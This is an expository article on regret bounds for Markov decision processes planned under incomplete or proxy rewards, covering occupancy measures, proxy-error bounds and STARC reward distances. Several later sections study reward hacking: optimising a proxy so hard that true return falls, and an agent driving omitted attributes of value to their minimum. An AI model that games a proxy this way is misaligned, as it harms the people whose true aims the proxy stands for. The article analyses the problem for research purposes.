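# Regret bounds for Markov decision processes with an incompletely specified reward

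## Decision processes, regret and incomplete rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. A decision-maker repeatedly observes the current state, takes an action and collects a reward. The next state depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The model fits problems such as scheduling maintenance, designing treatment protocols and sharing computing resources among servers. Textbook theory assumes that the decision-maker knows the reward of every action in every state, in which case efficient methods can compute the best plan. In practice the decision-maker often knows only part of the reward function: a range for each value, an imperfect stand-in, or a few examples of good behaviour.

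A plan made with partial knowledge of the reward may perform worse than the best plan for the true reward. The difference in performance is the plan's *regret*. A planner can often bound the regret without determining the reward exactly, because a plan's performance depends on the reward in a very simple way.

### States, policies and returns

Formally, an MDP consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) and a distribution α over starting states. A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for each action a. Its *expected discounted return*, or return for short, is

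V(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation runs over everything that chance and the policy might do. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, assume, then the return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is the sum of all the discount weights.

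In an MDP small enough to solve by hand, the decision-maker begins in a start state with reward 0 and has two actions. "Left" leads to state L and "right" leads to state R, and the decision-maker then stays in that state for ever. Each step in L gives a reward of 0.5. Each step in R gives a reward r_R, which the planner knows only to be between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

The policy that goes left collects nothing at step 0 and then 0.5 at every later step. The discount weights of those later steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9. So going left is worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Similarly, going right is worth 9 × r_R, which could be anything from 0 to 9.

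### Occupancy, and why return is linear in the reward

The number 9 in that calculation has nothing to do with rewards. It measures how much discounted time the policy spends in its end state, and it comes from the transitions and the discount factor alone. The general version is the *occupancy measure* of a policy:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The occupancy of a state-action pair (s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. In the example, the left policy has occupancy 1 on the pair (start, left), 9 on L and 0 everywhere else. These sum to 10, which is 1/(1−γ). The sum is the same for every policy, because every policy visits exactly one state-action pair at each step.

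A policy's return is its occupancy measure multiplied entry by entry with the reward and summed:

V(π, r) = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f.

The proof is short, and RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give each step. The return is the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). We split each term by state-action pair, using an indicator that equals 1 if the pair at step t is (s, a) and 0 otherwise. Within each piece the reward is the constant r(s, a), so it moves outside the expectation. The expected value of the indicator is the probability of being at (s, a) at step t. Summing these probabilities over t, discounted by γᵗ, gives f(s, a). The only delicate step is swapping the infinite sum with the expectation, which is valid because rewards are bounded and γ < 1.

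So for a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward. If the reward of one state-action pair changes by d, the return changes by d times that pair's occupancy. Raising r_R by 0.1 adds 0.9 to the return of going right and nothing to the return of going left, which never visits R. Large uncertainty about a reward can therefore be harmless if the policies worth considering rarely collect it, and small uncertainty can matter a lot in a state where a policy spends most of its time. Every bound on regret under an incomplete reward uses some form of this identity.

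Conventions differ on the scale of the occupancy measure f. In *Linear Programming*, a set of EPFL course slides, Cevher (2025) multiplies f by 1−γ to make it a probability distribution, as do Chi and colleagues. The left policy then has occupancy 0.1 at the start and 0.9 on L, and the identity becomes (1−γ)V = r·f. Anyone comparing bounds from two papers should first check which convention each uses, since they differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the example and 100 when γ = 0.99.

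Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, so for each state s

Σₐ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) f(s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). For state L under the left policy this gives 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9, as it should. Conversely, any non-negative f that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, and one can read the policy off: the probability of action a in state s is f(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. (In a state with zero occupancy the policy may do anything.) A policy that tosses a coin at the start and goes right with probability p has occupancy 9p on R and 9(1−p) on L, a weighted average of the two pure policies.

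As Cevher points out, this turns planning into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The return is a non-convex function of the probabilities π(a|s), but it is linear in f, as are the equations above. With a known reward, the planner maximises r·f over the valid occupancy measures and then computes the policy from the solution.

From a given starting distribution, policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions can do no better than memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state. RL Theory states a theorem that for any history-dependent policy there is a memoryless one with exactly the same occupancy measure. Equal occupancy means equal return under *every* reward function, so a planner can consider only memoryless policies without losing return, even when it doesn't know which reward is correct. The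 history here includes past states and actions but not past rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover policies that observe the rewards they collect and change course in response.

### Regret for one reward

Write F for the set of valid occupancy measures. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the regret of a policy with occupancy f under a reward r as

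R(f, r) = max over g in F of r·g − r·f.

The first term is the return of the best policy for r, and the second is the return of the policy actually chosen. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the chosen policy is optimal for r. In the left/right example the calculation at the two ends of the interval for r_R, and at its midpoint, goes like this:

| | r_R = 0 | r_R = 0.5 | r_R = 1 |
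|---|---|---|---|
| Return of left | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Return of right | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Regret of left | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Regret of right | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Left earns 4.5 in every column, so its regret changes only because the alternative gets better. Between the columns, left's regret stays at zero until r_R reaches 0.5 and then rises as 9r_R − 4.5. This kink is typical. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, note that the best achievable return, as a function of the reward, is the maximum of a family of linear functions, one for each policy, and is therefore convex and piecewise linear. The regret is also convex and piecewise linear, because it is this maximum minus the chosen policy's linear return.

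Regret has the same units as the reward, so doubling every reward doubles every regret. Adding 1 to every reward raises every return in the example by 10 but leaves every regret unchanged, because every policy has the same total occupancy.

A policy is *ε-optimal* for a reward r if its regret under r is at most ε. If r_R is 0.6, right has a return of 5.4 and left has a regret of 0.9, so left is 0.9-optimal for that reward. Whether 0.9 is small depends on the range of possible returns, which is 0 to 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. RL Theory and Chi and colleagues require the shortfall to be at most ε from every state, including states that the decision-maker would never reach from the actual starting distribution. This condition is strictly stronger, because a policy can choose bad actions in states it never visits without losing any return.

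### Regret of one policy and regret over many episodes

In reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn a policy from experience, "regret" more often means *cumulative* regret. The agent plays a sequence of K episodes, changing its policy as it learns, and every mistake adds to the total. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) defines this regret as the sum over all K episodes of the gap between the optimal return and the return of the policy played in that episode. In that paper the agent knows the rewards and has to discover the transitions, which is the reverse of planning with an incomplete reward.

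"Minimax regret" is ambiguous in the same way. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concerns cumulative regret, while *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) concerns a fixed policy's expected shortfall over a single episode. Lutz, Vos and colleagues still use the one-policy sense in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses both senses within a few lines. It defines the maximum regret of a single policy over a class of models, then quotes a rate that grows with the total number of steps played.

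The rates differ considerably from one-policy bounds. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a worst-case cumulative regret that grows more slowly than √(H³SAK). Zamir and colleagues give the first algorithm to match that rate without extra logarithmic factors, provided K is large enough. Although the total regret grows with K, the average per episode falls as 1/√K.

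That average connects the two notions. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard conversion, in which one of the K policies is drawn at random and its expected one-policy regret is the cumulative regret divided by K. At the rate above, an expected regret of ε takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. The reverse conversion is harder. A learner that permanently adopts a policy with regret ε satisfies an ε-optimality guarantee but still accumulates εK of regret. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proves that a guarantee of this kind is compatible with regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The same paper shows that a good cumulative bound doesn't cap the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε, since bad episodes may continue to occur as long as they become rare enough.

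None of these learning rates helps when the reward is never observed, because repetition lowers the regret per run only if it reveals the missing information. Suppose the planner faces the left/right problem K times, goes left each time and never learns r_R. If r_R is 1, each run adds 4.5 to the regret, for a total of 4.5K.

### Why the reward is the hard part

Regan and Boutilier treat the transitions as known and the reward as unknown because the dynamics of a system are often stable and can be estimated from data, whereas rewards express what a particular user wants. Rewards vary from one user to the next, and nobody can observe them directly outside a few settings with simple, objective performance measures. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction".

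Asking the user is difficult for three reasons, on their account. First, people have to translate a sense that some states are good and others bad into precise numbers, which decision analysts have long known to be extremely hard. Second, they have to do it for every state and action. One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems has just two servers, three levels of demand and three units of computing resource to allocate, yet it has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. The task is easier if the reward breaks up into a few separate attributes. Third, people easily confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. In the left/right example, the start state has a reward of zero, but a person might call it a good place to be because a long-term value of at least 4.5 is available from there. A planner who recorded that judgement as the state's reward would count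 future rewards twice.

### What partial knowledge looks like

The most direct form of partial knowledge is an interval for each reward, such as 0 to 1 for r_R. More generally, the planner may have linear constraints, such as "the reward in this state is at least as large as the reward in that one". Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper uses such constraints to define an *imprecise-reward MDP*, which replaces the single reward function r of an ordinary MDP with a bounded set of reward functions defined by linear inequalities. This *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with what the planner knows so far. The constraints may come from a domain expert, a user's answers to questions or observed behaviour. The set can also be a short list, as in the work of Lutz and colleagues, who use a finite number of candidate MDPs that may differ in their rewards, their transitions or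 both.

A *proxy reward* is a fully specified function that the planner optimises in place of the *true reward*, which expresses what is wanted. A proxy alone guarantees nothing about the true reward. If the proxy's error is known to be at most d at every state-action pair, then each true reward value again lies in an interval, now centred on the proxy's value. For example, a proxy that sets r_R to 0.5, with an error of at most 0.5 either way, gives the same information as the original interval.

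Demonstrations and comparisons give information about whole policies, and because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this information can be written as linear constraints on r. Suppose an expert's policy has occupancy f_E and the planner assumes that it is optimal. Then r·f_E ≥ r·g for the occupancy g of every other policy. In the example, if the expert goes right, the planner can infer that r_R is at least 0.5. A user who states a preference between two policies supplies one such inequality. Real experts and users make mistakes, so guarantees from this kind of data also need statistical assumptions. Even perfect data can be consistent with many rewards, so a learning algorithm may return a reward other than the intended one because the feedback fits both. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) set out to quantify the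 resulting loss of performance.

Finally, the planner may have a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. If no further information will arrive, a policy's expected return equals its return under the average reward, because return is linear in the reward. With r_R distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so left and right tie at 4.5. Their expected regrets also tie, at 1.125, the average of max(9r_R − 4.5, 0). These averages are only as reliable as the prior, and they don't bound the loss in any particular case. A planner who wants a bound must consider each policy's *maximum regret*, its largest regret over the whole feasible set, which is 4.5 for both left and right.

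## How much a bounded error in the reward can cost

Suppose the planner has a proxy reward r̂ and knows that it differs from the true reward r by at most δ at every state-action pair. The planner then looks for a policy that does well under the proxy. If the policy it finds is ε-optimal for the proxy, the policy's regret under the true reward is at most

ε + 2δ/(1−γ).

The first term measures how well the planner solved the proxy problem, and more computation can shrink it. The second term comes from the error in the proxy, so only better information about the reward can reduce it.

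### Proof of the basic bound

Let f be the occupancy measure of the chosen policy and g that of the best policy for the true reward. Every occupancy measure sums to 1/(1−γ), so changing each reward by at most δ changes a policy's return by at most δ/(1−γ). The proof uses this fact twice, once for f and once for g.

1. Switch from the true reward to the proxy. The best policy loses at most δ/(1−γ) of its return, so r·g ≤ r̂·g + δ/(1−γ).
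2. Stay with the proxy and switch policies. The chosen policy is ε-optimal for the proxy, so r̂·g ≤ r̂·f + ε.
3. Switch back to the true reward. The chosen policy loses at most δ/(1−γ), so r̂·f ≤ r·f + δ/(1−γ).

Chaining the inequalities shows that the regret, r·g − r·f, is at most ε + 2δ/(1−γ). The factor of 2 is there because the proxy can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one at the same time.

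Steps 1 and 3 are a special case of the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the change in a fixed policy's return when both the rewards and the transitions are slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, and use the same three-step argument to turn a bound on one policy's error into a bound on the loss from planning with a wrong model. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, prove the case ε = 0 for every starting state at once. The lemma is still in regular use, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates it with the same reward term, δ/(1−γ). *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a theorem on learned models in which the reward error again contributes 2δ/(1−γ),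 with separate terms for transition errors.

### One state and two actions are enough to reach the bound

The basic bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because an MDP with one state and two actions, a and b, attains it exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the proxy reward is 0.5 for both actions. Always choosing b is then optimal for the proxy, so ε = 0. If the true rewards are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, then δ = 0.1. Always choosing b loses 0.2 at every step, for a total regret of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2.

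The same construction works with a positive ε. If the proxy reward is 0.55 for a and 0.5 for b, choosing b has a proxy regret of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the true rewards are 0.65 for a and 0.4 for b, the true regret is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which again equals ε + 2δ/(1−γ).

For this to happen, the best policy must collect undervalued rewards at every step, the chosen policy must collect overvalued ones at every step, and every error must be as large as possible. Most problems aren't like that, and a planner who knows a bit more about the error or the policies can often prove a tighter bound.

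### Two refinements

Write e = r − r̂ for the error at each state-action pair. Adding a constant to every reward changes no regret, so an error that is the same everywhere does no harm. The planner can therefore shift the proxy, for the purposes of the proof, until its largest error upwards equals its largest error downwards. After the shift, the maximum error is half the *span* of e, which is its largest value minus its smallest. Substituting this into the basic bound gives

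regret ≤ ε + span(e)/(1−γ).

The span is never more than 2δ and can be much less. If a proxy understates every reward by between 0.3 and 0.4, then 2δ is 0.8 but the span is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, using the span in place of 2δ lowers the bound from 8 to 1.

The other refinement keeps track of where the two policies go. For any two policies, with occupancies g and f,

r·g − r·f = (r̂·g − r̂·f) + e·(g − f).

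This is an identity. The first bracket is the difference in proxy return, which is at most ε when f is ε-optimal for the proxy. The second term contains all of the loss from the proxy's error. It multiplies the error by the difference between the two policies' occupancies, so errors at state-action pairs that both policies visit equally often cancel out.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies Hölder's inequality to this identity for tasks that last H steps, which bounds the second term by the largest error times the sum of the absolute differences in occupancy. That sum is at most 2H, so the paper's bound is 2Hδ, the same crude bound with H in place of 1/(1−γ). A planner who knows that the two policies overlap can get a tighter bound by keeping the sum instead of replacing it with 2H. Since g and f have the same total, the total excess of g over f where g is larger equals the total excess of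 f over g where f is larger, an amount we call D. The second term is then at most span(e) × D, and D is never more than 1/(1−γ).

In the left/right example, suppose the proxy sets r_R to 0.5 but the true value is 1. Left and right tie under the proxy, and the planner goes left. The error is 0.5 on R and zero everywhere else, so δ and the span are both 0.5. The best policy goes right and spends 9 more units of discounted time on R than the left policy does.

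| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic bound | 2 × 0.5/0.1 | 10 |
| Bound with the span | 0.5/0.1 | 5 |
| Exact error term | 0.5 × 9 | 4.5 |
| Actual regret of going left | 9 − 4.5 | 4.5 |

The basic bound is uninformative here because no return in this example exceeds 9. The span bound is close because the error recurs at almost every step. It is slightly too high because it also includes an error at step 0, where the proxy is correct.

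The exact term is impractical because computing it requires the true error and the occupancy of the policy that is optimal under the true reward, and a planner who knew both would not need a bound. The planner can instead use the term's largest value over every policy and every error that is still possible, but finding it requires solving an optimisation problem rather than evaluating a formula.

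### Long horizons

At γ = 0.99 the factor 2/(1−γ) is 200, so an error of up to 0.05 at each state-action pair gives a regret bound of 10. That bound may be acceptable when returns can reach 100, but in many tasks the maximum return doesn't grow with the horizon. If the only reward is a single reward of 1 for finishing a job, no policy can have a regret above 1, so a bound of 10 is uninformative. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require a proxy accurate to within 0.0005 at every state-action pair. At γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.005 would be enough.

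The crude bound can be much too large because it counts the full error at every step forever. Suppose the best policy and the chosen policy behave differently for only the first five steps, then settle in the same state and take the same action. Their occupancies differ by at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 4.9. If the errors range from −0.05 to 0.05, the error term is at most 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49, compared with 10 from the crude bound.

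Lobel and Parr criticise the simulation lemma for becoming vacuous at high discount factors, but their criticism concerns errors in the transitions. Suppose the two models' next-state probabilities differ by a total of 0.02 in every state, with γ = 0.99 and no error in the rewards. The original lemma bounds the error in a fixed policy's return at 99 out of a possible 100, and Lobel and Parr reduce this bound to about 50. If the only error is 0.02 in the rewards, both versions give a bound of 2. So a better proof won't remove the 1/(1−γ) from the reward term, and the planner has to use structure such as overlapping policies.

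The crude bound is good enough when the error is tiny compared with 1−γ. For example, Zurek and Chen deliberately alter the rewards by at most 1/(2n²) in a problem with discount factor 1 − 1/n, and the bound limits the resulting loss to 1/n. With n = 100, γ is 0.99, the alteration is at most 0.00005 and the loss is at most 0.01.

### What near-optimality under the proxy leaves open

The bound holds for every policy that is ε-optimal for the proxy, and such policies can have very different true returns. When the proxy sets r_R to 0.5, left, right and every mixture of the two are optimal for the proxy. If the true r_R is 1, their true returns range from 4.5 to 9. The planner's tie-breaking rule determines which of these policies it chooses.

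*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that a reward function drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of having more than one optimal pattern of visits, but that many reward functions may have several ε-optimal ones. For any positive ε, every MDP that offers a real choice has a continuum of policies that are ε-optimal for the proxy, because a planner can mix a little of any other policy into an optimal one while losing little proxy return. The identity above implies that any two of these ε-optimal policies differ in true return by at most ε + span(e)/(1−γ).

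Within that range, solving the proxy problem more accurately can lower the true return. Suppose the proxy sets r_R to 0.48 and the true value is 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between left and right has a proxy return of 4.41, which is 0.09 short of the proxy optimum, and a true return of 6.75. Further optimisation leads to a policy that always goes left, which removes the shortfall but reduces the true return to 4.5. Regret therefore rises by 2.25 even though its upper bound falls by 0.09.

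*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a pair of rewards *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch between two of those policies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The paper proves that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all ε-suboptimal policies, for any ε > 0, only if they rank those policies in the same way or one of them is indifferent between them all. So unless the proxy ranks the near-optimal policies exactly right, or one of the rewards is indifferent between them, some switch between two of them will raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

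Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return in small simulated environments: grids, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and built ten proxies per run by blending it with the other in varying proportions. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true return. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked before the proxy was fully optimised and then fell. The figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for hand-written proxies.

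They explain this geometrically. The valid occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Optimising a proxy means moving as far as possible in one direction within this solid, which leads to a corner. As the proxy's error grows, the direction turns. The corner reached stays the same at first, then changes abruptly. In the left/right example, it changes when the proxy's value for R falls below 0.5, and a slightly smaller error would have caused no loss of reward.

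A reward error confined to a few transitions can be enough to make the proxy's optimal policy perform poorly under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this on three random MDPs, each with 729 deterministic policies. The researchers picked a target policy from the worst quarter by true return and added a bonus to the three transitions it visits most, making the bonus large enough that the proxy's optimal policy also fell in the worst quarter. The resulting policies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. Because the researchers designed the proxies to mislead, these results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

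The size of the error is also a poor guide to whether the proxy ranks policies correctly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward function separately by a tiny number c and by −c gives two rewards that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Optimising one produces the worst policy for the other. The basic bound still holds, because with such small rewards even the worst policy loses little. Conversely, two rewards can be far apart and rank policies identically, as when one is ten times the other. In an environment where every policy earns the same return, regret is zero however wrong the proxy is, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) concludes that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in every environment.

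### Proxies that omit something of value

All of these bounds need a finite δ that holds at every state-action pair. Testing a proxy on familiar states doesn't establish one, because the test doesn't measure the error elsewhere. No finite δ exists if the proxy leaves out part of what matters and that part can get worse without limit.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a proxy that omits some of what a person values. Their model is a resource allocation problem rather than an MDP, and has no randomness, discounting or policies. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, the *attributes*, and the person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are feasible. It is also strictly increasing in each attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute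 has a minimum value. The person gives an agent a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases in each of those, and the agent gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the state of the world converges under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is included in the proxy. This outcome is not necessarily disastrous, because the minimum might be tolerable.

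The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising any such proxy eventually drives utility to or below any given level u, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This happens if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. For example, it holds if utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

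The proof of the harmful direction starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise a counted one, which gives a higher proxy score than any acceptable state has. An agent that keeps raising the proxy score towards its maximum must therefore leave the acceptable set.

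An example with two attributes, x and y, shows how large the loss can be. Resources limit the attributes to x + y ≤ 0. For each attribute, every unit above zero adds 1 to utility and every unit below zero subtracts 2, but the proxy counts only x. The world starts at x = −10 and y = 10, with a utility of −20 + 10 = −10. As the agent moves resources from y to x, utility rises to its maximum of 0 at x = y = 0. After that, each unit moved adds 1 through x and subtracts 2 through y. Utility ends at the minimum value of y, whether that is −1,000 or −1,000,000.

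For any fixed minimum, this loss is finite and the span bound still holds. Suppose the proxy values x correctly and both attributes have a minimum of −1,000. The error is then the value of y, which ranges from −2,000 to 1,000, so the span is 3,000. Without discounting, the bound on regret is also 3,000, compared with an actual regret of 1,000. Lowering the minimum raises both the bound and the actual regret without limit, so even a tighter proof couldn't give a finite bound that covers every possible minimum. A finite MDP always has some finite δ, but a planner who doesn't know how bad the omitted attributes can get doesn't know δ.

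Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility peaks at 20 when each attribute is 5. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement peaks when those two are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, where utility is about 14.1. Utility can therefore fall from a good starting point in this example, but not without limit. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses resources instead of freeing them, so the agent has no reason to do it.

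The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises the proxy completely. In the two-attribute case, an agent that stopped at x = 0 would reach the best possible state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among several works that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason. However, someone has to monitor y to know when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't guarantee any gain in the worst case, because the agent might severely reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible improvement in one it includes, so the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The result improves if the agent is assumed never to waste resources. The person can then choose a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Small increases in that proxy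 are sure to increase utility, but the person has to update it before the state of the world has changed too much.

Their other remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. The proxy's error is then the same in every state the agent can reach, so the error has zero span and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to enforce when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has a list of them.

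## Measuring the distance between two reward functions by regret

Two reward functions can differ greatly entry by entry and still give every policy the same regret. Suppose that in the left/right example the reward for the step into R rises by 90 and the reward for each later step in R falls by 10. The discounted total of these changes is 90 − 10 × 9 = 0, so the return from going right is unchanged. But one entry has changed by 90, so the basic bound of 2δ/(1−γ) is 1,800, even though no return exceeds 9 before or after the edit.

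The comparison can also miss a real difference, such as the one between a tiny reward and its negative. Skalse and colleagues therefore construct a distance that depends only on how the two rewards rank policies. This requires knowing which changes to a reward don't change the ranking.

### Changes that preserve the ordering of policies

In work on reward distances, the reward usually depends on the next state too, so each transition from s to s′ under action a has its own value r(s, a, s′).

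*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The edit above is potential shaping with Φ(R) = 100 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Entering R adds 0.9 × 100 = 90, and each step spent there adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. In general, the term γΦ(s′) from entering a state cancels the discounted −Φ(s) from the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The starting distribution is the same for every policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Adding 1 to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ = −10 everywhere when γ = 0.9.

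Designers use shaping to give a learning agent more frequent feedback. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* draws on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. They showed that if an additive change to a reward is not potential shaping, then for some original reward and some transition probabilities, the old and new rewards have no optimal policy in common.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every entry, and hence every regret, by the same positive number.

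*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible next states of a given state and action while keeping their expected value fixed. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, a designer can replace rewards of 1 and 1 with 2 and 0. Transitions that never happen don't affect the expected value, so their rewards can be anything.

Skalse and colleagues rely on a theorem by Skalse and Abate that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other.

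### Building a STARC distance

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that are all computed in the same three steps. The planner first *canonicalises* each reward, replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping or redistribution. It then *normalises* each result by dividing it by its size, and *measures* the distance between the two standardised rewards.

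One way to canonicalise is to pick any fixed policy π, compute its return V(s) from each state s, and replace each entry with the expected value of

r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the next state s′. Skalse and colleagues call this value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It shapes the reward with V as the potential and then averages over next states. If someone has already shaped the reward with a potential Φ, then V is lower by exactly Φ and the two cancel. What remains is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout.

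In the left/right example, let π toss a fair coin at the start. Canonicalising four versions of the reward gives these values:

| State and action | r_R = 1 | r_R = 1, shaped with Φ(R) = 100 | r_R = 0.6 | r_R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, left | −2.25 | −2.25 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Start, right | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the shaping gone, the planner normalises each column by dividing it by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The columns for r_R = 1 and r_R = 0.6 both become −0.71 and 0.71, and the column for r_R = 0.4 becomes 0.71 and −0.71. The L2 distance between the standardised rewards is therefore 0 for r_R = 1 and r_R = 0.6, and 2 for r_R = 0.6 and r_R = 0.4, which is the largest distance possible. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024)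 notes that in larger problems almost all pairs of rewards are close to perpendicular, which puts them about √2, or 1.41, apart.

The distance between the rewards at 0.6 and 0.4 is 2, even though confusing them causes a regret of only 0.9, because 0.9 is the entire gap between the best and worst policies under either reward. STARC distances concern regret as a share of that gap, so a planner who cares about absolute losses has to multiply by the gap or go back to the sup-norm bound.

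### The bounds on regret

Write range(r) for the best return minus the worst return under the true reward r. Suppose the planner switches from a policy with occupancy g to one with occupancy f, and the return under the proxy r̂ does not fall. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all switches of this kind,

r·g − r·f ≤ U × range(r) × d(r, r̂).

If the distance is small, any amount of optimising the proxy can lose at most a small share of the return at stake. The regret of the proxy's optimal policy is the special case in which g is optimal for the true reward.

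A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards r and r̂, at least one switch of this kind loses at least L × range(r) × d(r, r̂). (Rewards under which all policies tie must also be at distance 0 from each other.) So if the distance is large, the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, or treats them as equal, and switching from the better to the worse loses a correspondingly large amount of reward.

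Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. In the left/right example, the constants are U = 1 and L = 1/2. A proxy with r_R = 0.5 standardises to all zeros, which is at distance 1 from any reward that distinguishes left from right. A planner using this proxy could lose the whole range. A proxy with the opposite ranking is at distance 2, and a planner using it can also lose the whole range.

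The proof of soundness applies the argument behind the basic bound to the standardised rewards. Switching policies without lowering the standardised proxy return can therefore lower the standardised true return by at most a constant times the distance. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this loss by the size of the canonicalised true reward. That size is at most a constant times range(r), because canonicalising removes anything that could make a reward large without affecting how policies compare.

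The completeness proof again uses the polytope of valid occupancy measures, where each reward is a vector. A small ball fits inside the polytope, within the lower-dimensional space that the polytope occupies. If the angle between the two reward vectors is θ, one can choose two opposite points on the ball that have equal return under the proxy. Their true returns differ by the length of the true reward vector times the ball's diameter times the sine of θ. For any possible STARC distance, θ is at least a constant times that distance, so the loss as a share of the range of true returns is also at least a constant times the distance.

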